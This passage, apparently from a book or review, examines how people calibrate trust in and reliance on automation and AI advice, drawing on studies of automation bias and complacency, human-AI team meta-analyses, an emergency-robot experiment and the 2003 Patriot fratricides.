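How much a person should rely on automation also depends on the stakes, which Lee and See's graph does not show. Suppose the clerk can check a recommendation by reading the whole file, which takes one minute and reveals any mistake. A mistake she misses takes 30 minutes to correct later. If the aid's reliability is *r*, accepting a recommendation unchecked leads to an average of 30 × (1 − *r*) minutes of correction. Checking saves time on average if this is more than one minute, so she should check whenever *r* is below 1 − 1/30, or about 96.7 percent. If a missed mistake takes only 5 minutes to correct, she should check only when *r* is below 80 percent.

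When each mistake loses her 30 minutes, she should therefore check every claim, because the aid is less than 96.7 percent reliable on both routine and unusual claims. Checking a thousand claims takes 1,000 minutes, whereas checking none would lose her 4,800. When each mistake loses her 5 minutes, she should check only the unusual claims. She then spends 200 minutes checking and loses 400 to the 80 mistakes on routine claims, for a total of 600. A clerk who thinks of the aid as 84 percent reliable on every claim would check nothing, because 84 percent is above the 80 percent threshold, and would lose 800 minutes.

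Her lack of specificity wastes 200 minutes when mistakes are minor, but makes no difference when they are serious, because she then checks everything anyway.

When checks miss some mistakes, an aid must be less reliable for checking to be worthwhile. If reading the file reveals only half of the aid's mistakes, and each missed mistake wastes 30 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the aid's reliability is below about 93.3 percent.

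Lee and See label the horizontal axis of their graph "automation capability (trustworthiness)", as if the two were the same. But by MITRE's definition, the aid would become less trustworthy if the consequences of mistakes became worse, even if its capability stayed the same.

### Objections to matching trust with capability

The clerk's belief is a percentage, so anyone can compare it with the aid's record. But trust questionnaires give scores such as 5.2 out of 7, and nobody can say whether that is too much trust in an aid that is right 84 percent of the time.

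Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways researchers try to get round this problem. The most common is to compare ratings of a reliable system with ratings of an unreliable one, and treat trust as calibrated if the reliable system scores higher. But people might overtrust both systems. Another is to calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, but that correlation could be perfect even for the woman whose trust rose by five points while reliability rose by fifty.

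A third group works out how much people should ideally rely on the system and measures how far they depart from it. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand some of them to an automated aid. Handing over 18 images might count as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust, depending on how reliable the aid was. This method gives a definite answer about behaviour but not necessarily about trust, because a participant may hand over too many images just to save herself work.

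Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, planned a game that would put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and choose what share of the work to give a robot called Otto, which sorts 20, 50 or 80 percent of its shapes in time. The game sets the belt's speed so that a player working alone sorts about 80 percent.

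But comparable scales alone don't show which amounts match. If a player can always sort 80 of every 100 shapes, she should hand Otto the 20 she would otherwise miss, whether it can sort 20 percent of them or 80 percent. Her best level of reliance would be the same at all three levels of capability.

A simpler solution is to ask people for the probability that a recommendation is right, then check how often recommendations given that probability are right. Researchers already judge weather forecasters this way, by checking whether it rains on 70 percent of the days with a forecast 70 percent chance of rain. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) found no such analysis in the six studies they reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. However, the method measures only belief, not the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

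Another objection is that people often don't know what a system can do. In most of the studies in Wischnewski's review, researchers avoided this problem by setting the system's reliability themselves, and none of the studies took place in the field. An airline or a hospital usually has only a limited record of a system's performance. An aid that made 2 mistakes in 50 trials has an observed reliability of 96 percent, but its true reliability could plausibly be 90 or 99 percent. The clerk who loses 30 minutes to each mistake should check the aid's work if its reliability is 90 percent, but not if it is 99.

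This is a serious problem for anyone judging whether a person's trust is calibrated, but less serious for someone deciding what to do. If the clerk checks an aid that is 99 percent reliable, she wastes about 0.7 of a minute per claim. If she doesn't check one that is 90 percent reliable, she loses two minutes per claim. So when she is unsure how reliable the aid is, she should lean towards checking.

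Good outcomes can also come from unjustified trust. Someone who trusts an aid because it has a friendly human face may happen to trust it exactly as much as it deserves. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust unwarranted when it comes from features like this, which have no effect on reliability. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* presumably arrived safely many times without comparing their GPS with a second source, but skipping the comparison was still unwise. Trust of this kind fails when the system changes, because the features it is based on stay the same.

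A person can have excellent reasons to follow an aid that is right 99 percent of the time and still encounter one of the rare cases when it is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether "appropriate" should mean that trust matches capability, that the person has good grounds for it, or that it leads to good decisions. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition. They propose sorting related terms, such as warranted, justified and meaningful trust, by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions. This would stop researchers from presenting evidence about beliefs, for example, as evidence about actions, but it would not tell a designer which kind of trust to aim for.

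### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many AI researchers now study whether people rely on advice appropriately, instead of studying trust. The choice matters because trust and reliance don't always change together. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI's errors reduced people's trust ratings more than their reliance on it. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

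Even people's reports of their own reliance are only a rough guide to how much they actually rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these reports correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so they accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed a two-part measure that compares people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both figures are needed because someone who accepts all advice would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

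Suppose the insurance clerk's mistakes are independent of the aid's. In a thousand claims, they will disagree on 296. Because there are only two departments, either the clerk or the aid must be right each time they disagree. The aid will be right on 168 of these claims and the clerk on 128. If she always follows the aid, she scores 100 percent for relative AI reliance and 0 percent for relative self-reliance. If she follows it only on routine claims, she scores 86 percent and 50 percent.

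That is her best policy unless she can learn more about individual claims. A score of 50 percent makes it look as though she gives up her own correct answers far too easily, but the score is calculated with hindsight that she doesn't have.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. The *baseline* is the payoff from always following whichever of the person or the AI is better overall, and the *benchmark* is the payoff the rational decision-maker gets by choosing case by case. If the only useful information about a claim is whether it is routine, the baseline in the clerk's example is 84 percent and the benchmark is 88. The clerk's judgement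 can therefore add at most 4 percentage points to what the aid achieves alone.

Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. *Reliance loss* comes from following the aid too often or too seldom when its answer differs from the person's. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. The rational decision-maker would follow the aid in 208 of the 296 disagreements, or about 70 percent. A clerk who follows it in 70 percent of disagreements but chooses them at random has no reliance loss, but she gets only about 83 percent of claims right, fewer than if she had followed the aid every time.

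Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers thought explanations had failed to help because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

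The main estimate of the benchmark overstates how well a rational decision-maker could do, because it assumes she could know the outcome of each case. The paper reports the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate. The method also needs a record of what each person would have answered without advice, which few workplaces keep.

The terms are still unsettled. Raees and Papangelis describe three competing views of appropriate reliance and report little research on which is valid. When a person starts with a wrong answer and adopts the AI's right one, this counts as "correct AI reliance" under one view and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

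### Whether people and AI do better together

If people knew when to rely on AI, a person and an AI together should usually do at least as well as either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

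The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). There were losses on tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

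In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 percent accurate both at classifying pictures of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 percent on the birds alone and 90 percent with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

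That explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and people may instead have had almost nothing to add. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a different experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that even the rational decision-maker gained very little from seeing people's answers. If the same was true here, people could only do harm by overruling the AI.

The meta-analysis measures performance, not trust, so it can't show that poorly calibrated trust caused the losses. In more than 95 percent of the systems it covered, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, and other arrangements may work better.

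Newer evidence on generative AI shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Its confidence interval also overlaps with the earlier one, so it is not good evidence that the problem has become worse.

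AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The clerk's best policy is similar, with the aid handling routine claims and the clerk handling unusual ones. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers divided the work in advance, and their average gain was not significant. The newer result is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways, so it gives researchers more reason to run such experiments than to expect them to succeed.

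### Confidence displays, explanations and forced pauses

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right about the current case. If the clerk's screen showed 90 percent for routine claims and 60 percent for unusual ones, she could raise her accuracy from 84 to 88 percent without telling the two kinds apart herself.

Tests of such displays have had mixed results. In studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, confidence levels, uncertainty information and regular updates on reliability helped people calibrate their trust and perform better, and updates worked better than a fixed figure. Another study found that showing the probability of each possible answer did not help. Some displays increased people's workload, and unreliable uncertainty cues led to overtrust. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well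 people and AI performed together.

These findings may be compatible, because a confidence display can improve decisions only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy and the person has a better alternative when confidence is low. If the clerk were right about only 55 percent of unusual claims, she should follow the aid even when it showed 60 percent confidence, so the display would not change what she should do.

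Explanations have a poorer record because they often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them, a difference that was not significant.

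A score can rise this way even if the person gets no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the clerk follows the aid in half the cases where they disagree, chosen at random, and an explanation leads her to follow it in 70 percent, also at random. Her accuracy rises from 82 to about 83 percent because the aid is right more often than she is when they disagree. With a worse aid, the same explanation would have lowered her accuracy.

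Some explanations help in one respect and harm in another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only pointed out features of the case. They also made people less likely to resist wrong advice than giving no explanation did. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations in Schemmer's 200-participant experiment affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

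The two meta-analyses appear to disagree about explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. But the 2026 result comes from comparing people using AI with people working alone. If the AI performs better than people do alone, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their results, so the finding doesn't show that explanations help people to recognise bad advice.

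Telling people when a system is right looks more promising than telling them how it reached its answer. In the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, some participants saw the AI's accuracy and others saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. Both groups had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy were better at telling which recommendations to accept.

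Designers can also show information only to people who seem to need it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which cues appeared when someone relied on a system too much or too little for its current accuracy. People who received these cues outperformed those who always saw information about the system's performance. *Adjust for Trust* applies the same idea to explanations. It notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them, and predicts that showing explanations only when trust is low will reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance as much.

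Forced pauses and similar devices make people think before they accept advice. There is little evidence for them here. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which forcing people to critically assess a system's trustworthiness improved the calibration of their trust, but better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Guo and colleagues suggest that such devices may help people who could judge the advice but lack the motivation. A pause might give the clerk time to notice that a claim is unusual, but it won't help her if she has no idea which claims the aid gets wrong.

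A pause also takes time in every case, including those where the advice was right. If a pause lasts one minute and a mistake wastes five, the pause has to prevent a mistake in at least one of every five claims it delays. The aid is wrong about only one routine claim in ten, so pausing on routine claims would lose time overall even if it prevented every mistake.

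## Psychological reasons for trusting too much or too little

Some influences on trust have little to do with the machine's abilities. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people using automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the model to self-driving vehicles, list culture, age and gender among its influences. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as the risk of the task and how busy or self-confident the person is at the time. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the particular system from its reputation or from using it.

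Suppose a driver is wary of gadgets, is late for an appointment, and remembers that her car scraped a wheel the last time it parked itself. Only the scraped wheel is evidence about this parking system, but the other two influences aren't necessarily mistakes. Her wariness works like the ideal observer's prior, and may accurately reflect her experience with the gadgets she has owned. Being late is a good reason to choose the faster way to park, though it shouldn't change her estimate of how often the system works. The layers therefore classify the causes of trust but don't identify which ones make it inaccurate.

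A person's general tendency to trust probably matters most at the start. Lee and See report from research on trust between people that this tendency has the most influence when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. The tendency isn't completely fixed. When people retook a well-known questionnaire about trusting others after seven months, their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.56.

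The kind of technology may also affect trust, although Pak and colleagues (2017) point out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that models of trust include little about it. Carlson, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Factors that Influence Trust*, asked 355 people about driverless cars and 382 about automated medical diagnosis. Understanding how the system works ranked in the top third of the factors that people said would affect their trust in a car, but in the bottom third for medical diagnosis. Carlson and colleagues think this is because patients look to a doctor to judge the machine's answer, whereas drivers have to judge the car for themselves.

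### The weight of person, system and setting

Hancock, Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2011) combined studies of trust in robots in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, affected trust the most. The setting had a moderate effect, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics had any. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues later did a similar analysis for AI, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and found significant predictors of trust among the characteristics of the AI, the setting and the person.

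Personality can matter more than the robot studies suggest, because the size of an effect depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. Suppose a good robot gets 30 points more trust than a bad one, and trusting people give any robot 10 points more than wary people do. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the robot accounts for 90 percent of the variation that these two factors cause, because variance depends on the square of the difference. In a hospital where everyone uses the same robot, all of that variation comes from differences between the people.

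The robot result is therefore useful to a designer deciding whether a better machine will usually get more trust, but much less useful to a manager trying to identify which of her staff will trust the machine too much.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated monitor checked for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

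For some participants the monitor's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer failures than the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

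Participants could detect the failures well enough when monitoring was their only task, but had trouble when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management. The monitor's consistency may itself have made them less watchful, because the constant condition included a monitor that was always poor as well as one that was always good. Participants whose monitor alternated between worse and better performance were regularly reminded to check it.

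A missed failure doesn't by itself prove that a participant checked too little, because every glance at the gauges takes attention away from the target. A participant who cared mainly about tracking might have divided her attention sensibly and still missed many failures. The experiment shows convincingly that steady automation and competing tasks reduce monitoring, but without a set penalty for each kind of error, it is harder to establish whether participants monitored less than they should have.

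### A puzzle about complacent people

Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a test of complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for people who scored low. If complacency is partly a matter of personality, the people with high scores should have missed more failures than those with low scores.

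Research on trust between people has found that those who readily trust others are not more gullible than average, and in one study they predicted other people's trustworthiness better than wary people did. Lee and See raise the possibility that people who readily trust automation are likewise better at adjusting their trust to what it can do, but say only that it deserves further study.

The explanation doesn't fit the result very well. An ability to adjust should help most when the automation's capability changes, but the surprising figures come from the condition in which it stayed constant. Adjusting well could also mean catching fewer failures, since someone who correctly recognised that a monitor was highly reliable might check it less and miss more of its rare errors.

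The experiment was also small. Singh and colleagues (1993) tested 24 non-pilots in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*. If they divided the participants evenly by condition and score, each group had about six people, and two or three unusually attentive participants could have produced much of the gap.

Singh and colleagues concluded that, among the high scorers, the more complacent people tended to catch fewer failures. The correlation between complacency and detection in this group was −0.42. This could be true even if high scorers did better than low scorers overall. But if about half of the 24 people had high scores, the correlation is also weak evidence. With a dozen people, it would have to reach about −0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The study is not a good reason to choose or reject operators by their complacency scores.

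### Automation bias

People show *automation bias* when they make a decision by relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the other information they have. This differs from complacency, which concerns how well they monitor the machine. Automation bias leads to *omission errors*, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it.

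Complacency and automation bias overlap, because someone who has stopped monitoring will make omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that attention is central to both. Commission errors are more distinctive, because the aid has drawn the person's attention to the thing she gets wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who didn't. Skitka, a psychologist, describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a moving target centred, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could make mistakes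 but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to report six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unreported events, compared with only 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, although the correct information was on the screen.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Someone who ignored the gauges and map and always obeyed the aid would have done almost as well, with 88 correct. An airline could still reasonably want such an aid, unless the events it gets wrong are the ones that cause crashes.

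The students made their errors even though they underestimated how reliable the aid was. It reported 94 percent of events, but their average estimate was 81 percent. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. If trust is a belief about reliability, these students trusted the aid too little while misusing it, and correcting their beliefs would have increased their trust.

Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). They answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may partly have been explaining their own behaviour.

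The report's account of perceived reliability is confusing. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the results somewhat contradictory. But she lists negative correlations between students' errors and the percentage of events they thought the aid got wrong. The natural reading is that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, which is unsurprising.

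### Pilots, partners and warnings

Even trained professionals can rely on automation more than they say they should. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to keep the engine running.

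Aviation Today also reports several explanations that Skitka's team considered. People take mental shortcuts, and they treat the computer as an authority. They may also put in less effort when they share a task, just as people tend to clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone.

If people slack off when they share a task with a computer, adding another person might not help much. Skitka's NASA report describes a test of this with 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students who worked alone.

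The same experiment tested three types of training. Students who learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of 6, and those who learned that they *must* check made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, which learned about automation bias itself, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them, made 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

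Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, since the best-trained students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. But training cut commission errors by about a third, which is still worthwhile. It makes sense that it reduced only this kind of error, because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to start looking when the aid gives no alert.

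Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several different mechanisms produce errors that look alike. People who want to correct these errors tend to choose training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. For example, a student who missed an event because she was tracking a target needs fewer things to do at once, not a lecture about trust.

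### Following a robot that had failed

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes an experiment that tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

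Robinette had expected people to ignore the robot after seeing it fail, but he said that all of the volunteers followed it. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that in the main experiment, 26 people followed the robot, two never left the room, and the researchers removed two others from the study. Robinette's "all" leaves out the two who stayed, but 26 out of 28 is still remarkable. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot's directions even when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

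Wagner took this to mean that people overestimate what robots know and think they never make mistakes. The volunteers may have had other reasons. Some said they followed the robot because of the sign on its side, which Lee and See would call trust in its purpose. A robot that is bad at finding conference rooms might still be good at finding exits, particularly if somebody built it for that. The volunteers also had only seconds to decide, and whoever put the robot there presumably knew the building.

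They also knew they were in a university study, though not what it was about. A volunteer might assume that the researchers wouldn't let her burn, or think that following the robot was still part of her task. She would then be trusting the researchers, and her behaviour would be weak evidence of what she thought of the robot. The team accepts that staging a convincing emergency is difficult. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls physical experiments of this kind "a daunting task" and describes a move to virtual reality. It also describes as still speculative the influence of people's attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and the robot's human likeness.

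Some evidence suggests that the volunteers were not just cooperating with an experiment. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Those people were also research participants, so the smoke and alarm seem to have made a difference, although a simulation on a screen differs from a smoky corridor in many ways. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But other people can have more influence than a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) cites simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

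### Looks and manner

Most people say that a machine's appearance has little effect on them. Carlson's respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much each of 28 factors would influence their trust in a driverless car. Statistics on the car's past performance ranked highest, with an average of 5.98. The car's looks ranked last at 3.01, and its ability to communicate well was also in the bottom third, at 4.60.

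Experiments suggest that people underestimate how much their trust in a system is influenced by features unrelated to its performance. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a simulated self-driving car. Giving the car a name, a gender and a voice made people trust it more, although these features did not help it drive.

People differ in how they respond to software that sounds confident. Lee and See cite research in which people with dominant personalities preferred software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A programmer can change the phrase without improving the advice.

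Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this problem harder to avoid because they write everything in fluent prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability a model internally assigned to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were.

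Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps shrank. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. That would reduce overconfidence on easy questions, but it wouldn't stop people from taking length as a sign of knowledge.

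Length and fluency are often good evidence that a human writer knows the subject. Suppose 80 percent of people who know a subject can write a fluent page about it, but only 20 percent of people who don't. A reader who thinks a stranger is as likely as not to know the subject should be 80 percent sure after reading the stranger's fluent page. Now suppose a program writes equally fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. Its fluency is no evidence that the answer is right, so a reader who starts at 50 percent should stay there. If she judges the program the way she judges people, which has worked well all her life, she will be 30 points too confident.

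Expressions of doubt can lower trust, just as fluency can raise it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with the search engine less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but...", conveys much the same information but had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

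As with confidence displays, hedging of this kind helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from an AI or a human.

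People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice when they should have taken it. Those with a little more knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how good they are.

If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a short introductory course could take people from using AI too little to relying on it too much. But they didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who knew a little about it may have been more enthusiastic to begin with. A course that taught people where a system fails might also have a different effect from casual experience. The participants were members of the public, not the officers who would make such decisions.

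Knowing about AI in general is different from knowing the task, and neither guarantees good monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew which instruments could have shown that there was no fire.

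## How organisations shape trust in automation

Many people rely on automation without having seen much of its record. A soldier may join the crew of a missile battery that has never fired in combat, and a magistrate may have to weigh a printout from an accounting system she has never used. Neither can count successes and failures as the ideal observer does. They depend on what other people tell them, and organisations strongly influence what they hear.

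According to Lee and See, a person can trust a stranger because of his reputation, gossip about him or his role. How far such trust spreads depends on how strongly people are connected, and on whether the listener can relate other people's situations to her own. For example, a story about an autopilot that failed in icing should mean little to a pilot who never flies in the cold. Some evidence suggested that trust in automation works in a similar way, but very few researchers had studied this when Lee and See wrote.

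### What second-hand evidence is worth

Gossip makes it easy to count one event several times. Suppose a pilot has no idea how good a new safety system is, and then hears that it rescued an aircraft. By the ideal observer's formula, one success should raise the reliability she expects from 1/2 to 2/3. If six colleagues tell her the same story and she thinks they are describing six rescues, she will expect 7/8.

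Bad stories multiply in the same way, and people can apply them to the wrong machine. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) reports a researcher in British defence saying that there is always somebody who won't trust a military system because of a story about an unrelated satnav.

People can trust an engineer because of the role, even if they know nothing of the engineer's reputation. This trust is justified only if education and regulation keep bad engineers out. If the college passes everyone and the regulator ignores complaints, the title is no evidence of ability. Similarly, an organisation can vouch for a machine by approving it, but how much that approval justifies trust depends on how likely the organisation was to reject a bad machine.

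Rules of use can also be evidence that a program is good. A new employee whose firm requires her to use a program may reasonably infer that somebody tested it. Suppose half the programs on the market are good, and the firm adopts 90 percent of the good ones it considers and 10 percent of the bad ones. She should be 90 percent sure that a required program is good. If the firm adopts 60 percent of the bad ones, perhaps because a director likes the salesman, she should be only 60 percent sure. She may be unable to tell which kind of firm she works for.

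Incentives can change what people do without giving them any evidence about how reliable the automation is. If a manager judges an insurance clerk only by how many claims she processes per hour, the clerk will probably stop checking the automated aid's recommendations, even if she thinks poorly of it. Training gives people such evidence if they see the machine fail and learn to recognise the signs, but it can also just drill them in accepting its output.

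### The Patriot crews of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F-18's pilot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, blames the way the Army had taught people to use the system. Hawley first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

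In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The logic is less reliable in Patriot, which works in lower and more crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

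When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because people can't follow each step of such an engagement fast enough. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley thinks the Army congratulated itself, grew complacent and came to trust the automatic mode more than it deserved. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but says he couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

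In the first of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders apparently wanted an extra check before anyone fired again, so they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

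This precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile approached the supposed target, it began searching with its own seeker and found the F-18.

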